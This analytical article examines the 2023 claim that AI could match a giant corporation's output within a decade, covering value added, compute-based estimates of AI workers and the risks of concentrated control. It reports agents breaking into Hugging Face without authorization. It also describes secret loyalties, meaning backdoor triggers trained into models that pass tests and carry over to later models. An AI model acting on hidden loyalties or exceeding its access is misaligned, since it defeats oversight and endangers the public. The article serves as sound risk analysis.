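# Risks from AI systems that could match large corporations in influence within a decade

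## What the claim says and how a corporation's influence is measured

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a short statement called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that it was "conceivable" that within a decade AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations". People who take that prospect seriously worry either that a handful of people would control such a system with nobody outside able to check them, or that no person would control it at all.

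The statement appeared on 22 May 2023, so the ten years end in May 2033. It calls the outcome "conceivable" but gives no probability, so any estimate of the odds has to come from other forecasters. If the outcome hasn't happened by 2033, that would not prove the three authors wrong, because conceivable things often don't happen.

*Governance of superintelligence* warns of existential risk, which usually means human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It compares the technology with nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and so proposes an international inspectorate. But it attaches the risk to superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and not to corporate-sized output as such. It defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do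 most intellectual work about as well as people can. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted at the time that the term was left unspecified. *Governance of superintelligence* also gives no argument that leads from a corporation's worth of work to a catastrophe, so other people have had to supply one.

Early readers argued over whether the corporation sentence was a euphemism. In an online discussion of the statement, one suspected that its authors expected something closer to thousands of years of scientific and economic progress in a short time, and had chosen a tamer image so that the public would listen. A reader who worked at OpenAI and had commented on the draft disagreed. That reader didn't much like the analogy either, but thought most people would already find it crazy that computers may soon rival a giant company, and that comparing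 your own product to nuclear weapons does not play it down. Someone with long experience of corporate research thought the image was accurate, because once software can do one researcher's job, a hundred copies can do the job of a hundred researchers.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle what private expectations lay behind the claim, but the suspicious reader was right to question the wording, because the two halves of the sentence fit together badly. If AI surpasses experts in most fields, and running another copy takes only computing power, its output would exceed one corporation's unless something else limited it, such as a shortage of chips or the slowness of physical work. Matching a corporation's output therefore makes more sense as a milestone on the way to superintelligence than as a description of it.

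A second ambiguity is whether "AI systems" means all the AI in the world added together or one set of systems that somebody (or something) directs as a unit. Both worries depend on the latter meaning, since nobody steers a whole industry and its total output is therefore no great cause for alarm. In this sense, a corporation-scale AI system is a set of AI agents under common direction that does as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account.

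OpenAI returned to the comparison a year later. On 9 July 2024 it showed its staff a five-level scale of AI progress, which Bloomberg reported two days later, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels, from lowest to highest, as chatbots, "reasoners", agents, "innovators" and "organizations". On this scale, agents can act for a user over several days, and "organizations" are AI that can do the work of an organization. OpenAI placed itself on the first level at the time and thought it was close to the second, where a system solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate.

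The top level doesn't specify the size of the organization, which could be a village bakery or Amazon. It is also unclear where human-level AI falls on the scale, and Goldman (2024) asked "where is AGI?" in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. Another early objection was that the upper levels already describe something beyond human level, since organizations routinely do things that no single person could. That objection seems right, and it matters because an AI could do the work of an organization without matching the amount of work a very large one does.

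### Output, organization and power

People who cite the 2023 sentence tend to slide between three claims.

The most modest version of the claim is that AI does work worth as much as a giant company's, whoever makes the decisions. For example, a million copies of an agent could answer customers' calls and process their claims while human managers choose the markets, set the prices and sign the contracts. This is an AI workforce, meaning many copies of AI agents working at the same time for one owner or operator. With enough copies, it would match a large corporation's output without managing anything.

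A different claim is that AI can act as an organization. It would have to set priorities, divide up the work, detect its own mistakes and deal with suppliers for months without people coordinating it. A business in which AI agents do nearly all the work, including management, is usually called an automated firm. An automated firm that sold a few hundred dollars' worth of phone cases a week would satisfy this claim but have far less influence than a large corporation.

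A large corporation also has power over markets and governments. It can move prices, pressure suppliers, threaten to take its jobs elsewhere and get a minister on the phone. Some of that power comes from how much it produces, and some comes from what it owns, what it has promised to buy and whom its executives know. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that automation could leave most of the capacity to earn money and get things done with a few organizations. It asks separately whether that capacity would turn into political power, and grants that existing laws and institutions might keep it within limits. It also points out that powerful people would fight to keep what they have.

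The later arguments depend on different claims. Forecasts that AI will do a giant company's work within years require only that AI match the company's output, although the bolder forecasts also include management. The fear that a few people will be in control depends on AI producing a large output under common direction, and on that output leading to power. It doesn't require AI that can organize itself, because the people at the top can do the organizing. The fear that nobody will be in control does require AI that can organize itself, even if its output doesn't match Amazon's, because AI that cannot keep a plan going without human help is unlikely to escape human direction for long.

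That second fear also requires misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed 88 risk factors in a 2026 securities filing. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company opened the list with a warning that its models had behaved in misaligned ways and might do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody had directed. The warning is a record that the behavior has already occurred, but it does not measure how likely the harm is, because a company's lawyers have reasons to list every risk they can think of.

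Sceptics can reject the argument at any of these steps. They may doubt that AI will produce so much, or accept that it will but doubt that it can manage an organisation, or accept both and expect courts, rivals and voters to limit its power. An experiment in which an AI agent runs a shop provides evidence about its ability to manage, but very little about the power it could gain.

### How to size up a corporation

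Revenue, which newspapers usually use to rank companies, is a poor measure for comparing how much work they do. If a supermarket buys a jar of coffee for $6 and sells it for $8, its revenue is $8, but farmers, roasters and shippers did most of the work that the price covers. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. For the supermarket, that is $2, minus what it pays other companies for electricity and trucking. Economists like this measure because it doesn't count anyone's work twice, and the total for all producers roughly equals gross domestic product. It is also the closest measure of what the 2023 sentence calls "productive activity".

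Anthropic makes a handy worked example, since it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to open its books first. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, and it had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its largest purchase by far is compute, the use of chips and data centers. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* the quarter's bill for compute and infrastructure comes to $10 billion. The calculation then goes:

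- revenue of $16.96 billion minus compute and infrastructure of $10 billion leaves value added of about $7 billion for the quarter;
- $7 billion divided by 5,300 employees is about $1.3 million each;
- at that pace for a full year, each employee accounts for a little over $5 million.

This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Anthropic also buys advertising, legal advice and much else from other firms, and subtracting those purchases would lower the result. Some of the compute presumably went into training future models, and treating that spending as investment instead of subtracting it would raise the result. So would not subtracting any wear on equipment that Anthropic itself owns. The nine-month figures give a partial check. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period of 2025, which implies a total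 of about $18.8 billion against revenue of $33.24 billion. That puts value added at 44% of sales, close to the quarter's 41%.

For the same 5,300 employees, output per employee depends heavily on how output is measured. Using the quarter's revenue instead of its value added raises the annualized figure to almost $13 million per employee. Anthropic itself advertises $6.6 million because it uses revenue over the previous twelve months, when sales were much smaller.

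At the quarter's pace, Anthropic adds about $28 billion of value a year. Gross world product in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to World Bank figures reported by Mint, so Anthropic's share is about one part in 4,200. 80,000 Hours says no company earns as much as 1% of world output, so even an AI system that matched the largest corporation would be a small part of the world economy.

Headcount gives a different result. 80,000 Hours says Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, nearly three hundred times Anthropic's staff. Headcount is a crude measure of work done, but it is quite a good measure of how many people a company must hire and keep willing, which is where a corporation-scale AI system would differ most from a corporation. Counting an agent's running copies would not make the two comparable, because an operator can start or stop copies at will and none of them can resign.

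Market value, the price of all a company's shares, measures what investors expect, not the work a company does, and it depends on which shares are counted. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted". The diluted count includes shares promised to employees and others, and the $2 trillion in the headline fits that count. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a closing price of $97, and its $1.3 trillion fits the count of existing shares. The two headlines therefore make the day's fall look steeper than the actual 13% drop in share price, from $111.50 to $97.

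Analysts disagreed by far more than that. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, roughly a ninth of the first-day value. Because so much of the price depends on hopes, critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating their prospects. People also often compare market value with gross domestic product, which adds to the confusion because market value reflects a company's whole expected future, while GDP measures a single year's production.

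Political influence is usually measured by political spending, but no measure is good. American companies must disclose what they pay to lobby federal officials, but money can also reach politics through groups that do not name their donors, and a firm that employs half a town may have influence without spending anything. How much other companies depend on a firm is often a better indicator, and this kind of influence can be much greater than the firm's output would suggest. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Suppliers that have built data centers because of such commitments have a large stake in Anthropic's survival. Business Today reported that shares in Nvidia,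 Oracle and other AI-related companies fell in the autumn of 2026 when investors learned that OpenAI's sales were lower than they had thought.

### A large developer is not yet a corporation-scale system

OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming large corporations themselves, but their sales are a doubtful measure of progress toward the 2023 claim, partly because most of the sales figures are run rates. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from sales over a shorter period, rather than counting revenue already booked (Fortune, 2026). Companies also calculate it differently. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

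Those differences led investors to overestimate OpenAI's run rate by about $20 billion in 2026. They had used Anthropic's method to estimate it at $40 billion for August. When OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they applied the percentage to that estimate and got about $70 billion for September. The correct figure was about $50 billion, Business Today reported. Actual quarterly revenue is easier to compare, though the two companies have historically calculated that differently too, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

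| Developer | Figure | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion revenue | July to September 2026 | Company's filing with the US securities regulator (Financial Express); interim figures of this kind are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic | $65 billion run rate | End of July 2026 | Unaudited (Business Today) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion revenue | July to September 2026 | One unnamed person; unaudited (The Straits Times) |
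| OpenAI | $50 billion run rate | End of November 2026 | Unnamed people; unaudited (Hindustan Times) |

Based on figures in Fortune, Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about sixteenfold in a year, from $4 billion in July 2025. OpenAI's hardly changed between September and November 2026 and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

But a developer's revenue is what customers pay for access to AI, which can differ greatly from the value of the work the AI does. If an insurer pays $1,000 for an agent that saves it $10,000 of clerical work, the other $9,000 goes to the insurer or its customers. Some revenue corresponds to little useful work. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably included rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. A corporation-scale AI system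 might also develop inside a bank or a defense ministry, where no developer's sales figures would reveal it.

People at the AI developers still decide what the agents are for. According to company figures reported in Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's headcount still grew by about 170% in a year. Its formal chain of command is entirely human. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters through a company of their own, and a trust has the authority to elect a majority of the board. OpenAI's post *The work now within reach* (2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which people set the research priorities and judge the results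 while agents give them more capacity to pursue ideas. Both companies sell agents and would gain little by playing down what agents can do, so their admission that people still direct the work deserves some weight.

The loosest reading of the 2023 sentence counts developers' sales as a measure of work done by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $108 billion a year. Few companies ever reach that size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* examines seven companies that had reached $100 billion in yearly revenue, six of them within the past fifteen years. The very largest corporations have yearly sales of several hundred billion dollars. On this reading, the two leading developers combined were part of the way to the revenue of the largest corporations, with more than six years left, though humans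 ran both companies and millions of customers each used the AI for their own ends.

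## The view that AI could do a large corporation's work within years

Some people at the AI companies expect far more than one corporation's worth of work. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2023 statement, told a reporter for The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* (2023) that he pictured future AI as "an automated organization that does science and engineering and development and manufacturing" more than as a clever person. Watching OpenAI's bots cooperate as if by telepathy in the video game Dota 2 had helped him imagine it. He guessed that a single "autonomous corporation" would be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles. He offered no calculation for the 50, so it is only a rough sign of what he expected. Still, it lends some support to the early reader who suspected that the statement's image was deliberately tame.

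In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use a computer as a remote employee does and spend days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when needed. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

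Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. He uses the number in a thought experiment about what a national security adviser should worry about, and doesn't derive it. The speeds he gives don't quite match, since the same sentence describes the geniuses as hundreds of times faster than people and then as ten times faster. He saw a decent chance that such AI would arrive within one or two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few, but granted that it could take considerably longer. Amodei's company sells AI, which gives him a reason to make it sound impressive. He acknowledged in the 2024 essay that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they talk about the benefits.

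Dean Ball makes a more modest claim than Amodei and doesn't quantify the change he expects. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI could concentrate power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a post giving his personal view, he wrote that AI would change firms "at a structural level", much as railroads gave rise to the modern corporation run by professional managers. A few weeks later, in an interview with Berruezo, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), he called AIs that are independent economic actors "probably inevitable at this point", though he wanted the law to stop them from owning property.

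None of them explains in much detail how an automated firm would operate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI can do basically anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

### From one capable model to a company

A copied worker is useful only if the original can do the job, so AI has to reach expert level at most of what a company's staff do. Amodei cites the trend as evidence that it will. Models that struggled with elementary arithmetic three years earlier were starting to solve open mathematical problems by January 2026, and some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to AI. If the trend continues, which he admits is not certain, he thinks AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. In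 a later interview with Patel, Sutskever discussed how uneven models' abilities are and why people generalize better than models do.

AI with large gaps in its skills could make a company far more productive, but a small staff could match the largest corporations only with AI that has almost no gaps. If AI could do 95% of a software company's work instantly and for free, the staff would spend all their time on the remaining 5%. The company could then do at most twenty times as much as before, because people would still have to do their part of every job. On these assumptions, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would have the capacity of about 106,000 people. For them to match the 1.5 million people who work at Amazon, AI would have to take over about 99.6% of the work.

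A company that wants another good engineer has to find and train one, sometimes for years, but an AI developer that has trained a skilled model pays only for the computing power each extra copy uses. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers. Google could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Because thousands of copies would share the cost of training, it could afford to train the original more thoroughly than any employee has ever been trained.

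In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI roughly estimated the saving in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, could do the same task for $1 to $10.

Amodei adds that the chips used to train a model could later run millions of copies of it. Inference Magazine, in *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, called a similar assumption about AI researchers "irregular". Chips running copies can't also train a better model, and a developer that stops training will soon fall behind its rivals.

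The copies would also work fast and without breaks. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a copy that thought at ten times human speed all week would do 42 weeks of one employee's work in that time. But companies spend a lot of time waiting. Laboratory cells take time to grow, customers take days to reply, and a drug trial takes as long as the law and patients' bodies require. Amodei makes a similar point, comparing intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are little use without planes. He expects very capable AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, but not in seconds or days. An automated firm would presumably gain most from its speed in work that mainly involves other software, and least in work that requires building or testing physical things.

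Copies of an AI could also share what they learn. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has to rely on filtered reports and dashboards, so most of what his employees know never reaches him. Patel imagines a central AI manager, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialized copies of itself and absorbs what they find out. It might do so through written summaries, the numerical patterns that models use internally, or direct changes to its parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. His nearest real example of learning from many workers at once is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but driving is very different from running a company.

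In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball cites the incident as a case of agents building on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated or authorized.

Pichai can't oversee Google's 200,000 employees himself, but copies of one AI manager could. They could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and handle every negotiation according to a single plan. Patel thinks this would end the principal-agent problem inside the company, which is the difficulty an owner has in getting employees to serve the owner's interests instead of their own. That holds only if the copies share the company's goals. He also expects the problem to get worse between shareholders and management, because the AI management would know everything and the shareholders would know as little as they do now.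 Because a single good decision by top management could be worth billions, he thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for the chief executive alone.

It is less clear how large such a company would grow. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because they save the cost of negotiating each piece of work separately. On his theory, firms can grow larger when coordinating people inside them is cheaper, so Patel expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. He also expects them to reproduce, because a successful automated firm could copy its workers and habits into a new industry, which a human company can't do. But he doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the whole economy. A firm needs profits and losses as an outside test of whether its plans work, and without competitors it could follow bad plans for a long time.

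Finally, the firm could spend its earnings on more workers. Human companies do this too, but they compete for a limited supply of people that grows slowly. An automated firm could buy or rent more chips to run more AI workers, whose earnings could pay for still more chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats the whole economy as a similar loop. Investment adds computing power, which adds "digital workers" and lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment.

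Computing power has grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its sales ran at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so investors had to cover the shortfall. Growth in computing power therefore currently depends on investors' hopes as well as on what AI agents earn. Epoch AI also warns, in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building chips at an accelerating pace would require dramatic economic changes.

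Falling prices make up for some of this. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a firm content with last year's quality could get far more work from the same budget. One reader of Patel's essay raised a problem that cheaper chips wouldn't solve. When Google replaces an engineer, the rest of the economy loses a customer, and Google depends on advertising by companies that need customers. One firm could ignore that, but if most firms automated, they would still need buyers for what they made.

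### How many workers the chips could run

A simple formula gives the number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run at once. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations. Let F be the number of operations that the chips can do per second, and u the share of that capacity that they usefully employ. Let c be the number of operations per token. Then:

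- the chips produce F × u / c tokens per second;
- if each worker needs r tokens per second, the number of workers is N = F × u / (c × r).

For example, with F = 10^21, u = 0.1, c = 10^12 and r = 50, the chips produce 10^8 tokens per second, enough for 2 million workers.

Better inputs are available for OpenAI, though none is exact. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to running models and the rest to research and training. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low precision developers use to run models, so half of that computing power gives an F of about 1.7 × 10^21.

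Epoch AI assumed that u was between 5% and 30%, and its estimate of OpenAI's total daily operations implies a u of about 12%. It put c for GPT-5 at between 100 billion and 600 billion.

The hardest input to choose is r, because it determines what counts as a worker. METR, which tests AI agents, gives models software tasks and compares their performance with the time people need for the same tasks. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A copy would therefore need about 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep pace with one person.

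| Input | Fewest workers | Middle | Most workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, operations per second | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| u, share usefully employed | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| c, operations per token | 6 × 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 10^11 |
| r, tokens per second per worker | 280 | 90 | 28 |
| N, workers at once | about 500,000 | about 9 million | about 180 million |

The low end of the range combines all the unfavorable guesses and the high end all the favorable ones, so the true figure probably lies well inside the range. The inputs also mix chips from the end of 2025 with a model from a few months earlier, and newer models may need more or fewer operations per token. Nine million AI workers running day and night would do as much as 27 million people on eight-hour shifts, but only on tasks that the model can do.

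Even so, the middle figure may be too high for the kind of work that companies need, because the formula counts arithmetic and accounts for memory only through u. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory as well as calculate with them. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. But a parameter stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, so a chip that served a single worker would spend more than 99% of its time waiting. Developers get round this by serving many workers together, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for about 300 of them.

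Unfortunately, each worker also has a private record of its task so far, and the chip has to fetch that as well. Workers on different tasks can't share these records. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and that each of 300 workers has a record of 5 gigabytes:

- to give every worker one more token, the chips must fetch 100 + 300 × 5 = 1,600 gigabytes instead of 100;
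- that takes sixteen times as long, so u can't exceed about 6%, however fast the chips calculate.

A company's work includes many long tasks. An AI agent's record of its work grows as it goes, so memory speed, or bandwidth, limits long tasks most. Epoch AI notes that bandwidth is typically the bottleneck when a model writes while drawing on a long record. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI advances very fast, uses memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed to estimate the number of research agents.

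Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million people. Epoch AI started from fewer chips and also looked at how much people were using ChatGPT, which led to an estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a worker is defined as processing tokens at the speed people think, OpenAI had about 80 million workers. If a worker is defined as needing as many tokens as GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, it had 2.4 million to 24 million. A cruder method, which compares OpenAI's chips with a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives only about 100,000. The choice of definition can change the estimate by a factor of several hundred, far more than any likely error in counting the chips.

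*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, estimates 6.8 million digital workers for the entire world, about the same as Epoch AI's figure for one company. It assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week. One of its methods starts from what customers pay for AI, so that method comes closer to counting the workers people already pay for than the workers the chips could run.

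Forecasters expect enough computing power to run many more AI workers. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. With the middle inputs, Amodei's country of geniuses, taken as 50 million workers at ten times human speed, would need about 47 million H100s, or 27 times all the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is possible on that timetable only if one system gets close to half the world's chips or if models come to need much less computing power per task. Recent price falls make such a reduction fairly plausible, although a genius might also need more computing power than GPT-5.

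The agent workforces that developers direct today are much smaller. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, nearly six for every employee. If Claude needs about as much compute as GPT-5, half of the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could run about 6 million workers, 200 times as many. Agents on other platforms may account for some of the difference, but much of it is capacity that Anthropic sells to customers, who direct their agents separately.

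### Macrohard

In August 2025 Elon Musk announced Macrohard, a software company that would consist entirely of AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft, but Musk insisted that the project was real. He reasoned that software companies don't manufacture physical hardware, so AI should in principle be able to simulate them. Amodei's limits would slow an automated firm least in software, although a software company also has to win customers' trust, settle disputes and answer to courts.

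Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, had plenty of computing power for Macrohard. Epoch AI estimates that the company used the equivalent of 615,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. With the middle inputs, half of that would run about 3 million AI workers at once, many times the number of people Microsoft employs.

By September 2026, however, SpaceX was renting some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, which compete with SpaceXAI. This suggests that Macrohard was not short of chips, and that a year after the announcement Musk's own agents were not the most profitable use for all of them. It doesn't prove that Macrohard had failed, since a company may rent out chips simply because the rent is good. Musk's announcement shows that a rich and determined owner wants an automated firm, but evidence that he has one would have to include products, customers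 and accounts that outsiders can inspect.

### Copies with the same faults

A thousand copies of one AI model have the same strengths and weaknesses, unlike a thousand human employees. If each reviewer misses one serious bug in ten, two people whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss about one in a hundred. Two copies of one model will tend to miss the same bugs, so their combined failure rate stays closer to one in ten. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's answers, so a second review can catch a slip, but it is much less likely to catch an error caused by knowledge the model lacks.

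The same problem makes Patel's single manager riskier than he suggests. Google's 30,000 middle managers may be slow and quarrelsome, but any of them might notice that a plan is foolish. If copies of one manager replace them all, a mistake in that manager's judgment reaches every product at once. The company could use specialized copies or have another developer's model check the work, but both remedies give up some of the advantages of copying, since different models can't pool what they know as easily as identical ones. Patel's outside test, the market, would catch bad judgment eventually, but only after the company had lost money and perhaps harmed its customers.

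The worker count also leaves out quality. Epoch AI says its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because many tasks are beyond AI however much computing power it uses. If no agent can negotiate a lease, adding more agents doesn't help. Extra workers also help less when the work is sequential, as when each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

Sales are only a weak check on the count, because the result depends on the price assumed for an hour of work. If 7 million digital workers each did 2,000 hours a year of work worth $50 an hour, their work would be worth $700 billion a year, many times OpenAI's sales. At Epoch AI's price of $1 to $10 for the same hour, it would bring in $14 billion to $140 billion, a range that includes OpenAI's sales. Low sales could mean that the work is poor, that it is cheap, or that many of the workers are answering questions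 for users who don't pay. Telling these apart would require giving agents a company's real work and measuring how much of it they finish.

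## The view that the main danger is the few people in control

Some people think the danger becomes serious once AI agents can do a giant company's work and follow every instruction, because very few people might be giving the instructions. Until now, large undertakings have needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. Employees can refuse an order, work slowly, resign or call a journalist, so their leaders have to avoid plans that too many of them would find intolerable. An obedient AI workforce would remove that limit. The result could be concentrated control, in which very few people direct an AI workforce and nobody outside can check them.

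Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person who knows about a crime has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − 0.999^n:

- if all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees know, the chance is about 99.5%;
- if only 25 people know, it is about 2.5%.

Human employees influence one another, and a leader can choose loyal ones and tell the rest nothing. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, so a project can need many people without giving them much say. The need for people's cooperation limits a leader most when those people can see what their work is for. For example, a general can't easily order troops to surround a parliament without the troops realizing what they are being used for.

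An automated firm would do without some of the people a corporation needs today, but not all of them.

| People who must cooperate | In a human-run corporation | In an automated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, clerks and salespeople | Can refuse, strike, resign or leak | AI agents replace them |
| Middle managers | Can question an order, delay it or water it down | AI agents replace them |
| Directors and large shareholders | Can dismiss the chief executive | Keep that power, but learn mostly what the AI management reports |
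| People who control the agents' training and instructions | Have little importance | Can redirect the whole workforce |
| Chipmakers, power companies and data-center technicians | Are some suppliers among many | Can bring the whole workforce to a halt |
| Customers, banks, courts and police | Can stop buying, freeze accounts or enforce the law | Keep these powers unless AI replaces them too |

A corporation-scale AI system in an otherwise ordinary country would mainly free its owners from needing their employees' cooperation. An automated Amazon would still need customers and would still be subject to the state, since a court could order the police to enter its buildings. For a few people to rule the country, AI would also have to replace people in the army and the civil service.

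The argument also depends on the agents obeying. Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and if one copy refuses an order, most of the others probably would too, because they share the same training. In principle, such a model could be a stronger check than thousands of employees who depend on their salaries. But whoever controls the training could make every copy willing to comply, which no chief executive can do with human staff.

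### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Dean Ball extends the argument from companies to states. In the August 2026 post where he compares AI's effect on firms to that of the railroads, he also writes that political power has always rested on labor. Rulers needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and paid for them by taxing people's wages or production. Even a harsh ruler therefore depended on many people's cooperation.

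Ball thinks AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, software could run much of the bureaucracy, and the state could collect its revenue from the output of data centers. Citizens might still vote, but a government that ignored them would no longer risk losing its army or its income. Ball calls written limits on power "parchment barriers," a phrase from James Madison, who thought such limits could not prevent tyranny by themselves.

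Oil states are a partial test of the claim about taxes. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their revenue from oil and collect little income tax, and their citizens have little say in government. Norway also has a great deal of oil money but is still a democracy. It was already one when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's growing independence from taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to serve as soldiers and police officers, so its example can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them for those jobs either.

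Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, has described how such a change could happen without a coup. In the future she outlined to 80,000 Hours, Americans still hold elections, and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe. In the same interview, she said that checks and balances had developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it was unclear whether they would work at the speed of AI. A court that takes a year to rule on a decision is less useful if an AI workforce can make that decision irreversible in a week.

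### How AI could come to serve a few people

Ball's argument leaves out how a small group would get AI to serve it instead of the government or company that is supposed to be in charge. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden addressed that question in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025. They describe three mechanisms: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

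The simplest case is open loyalty, where a government might build military AI to obey the head of state even when an order breaks the law. Armies value obedience, so the design might look sensible, but 80,000 Hours calls it a flawed command structure. A drone built this way would carry out an order to arrest the opposition, which a human officer could refuse. The weakness for a plotter is that legislators can see open loyalty in the specifications and forbid it.

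A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a person or group other than those it officially works for. Someone with access to a model's training could, for example, reward it for helping them whenever a certain phrase appears and for behaving normally otherwise. The model would pass ordinary tests, so companies and ministries would buy it. If it then helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and one of those models might eventually run part of an army.

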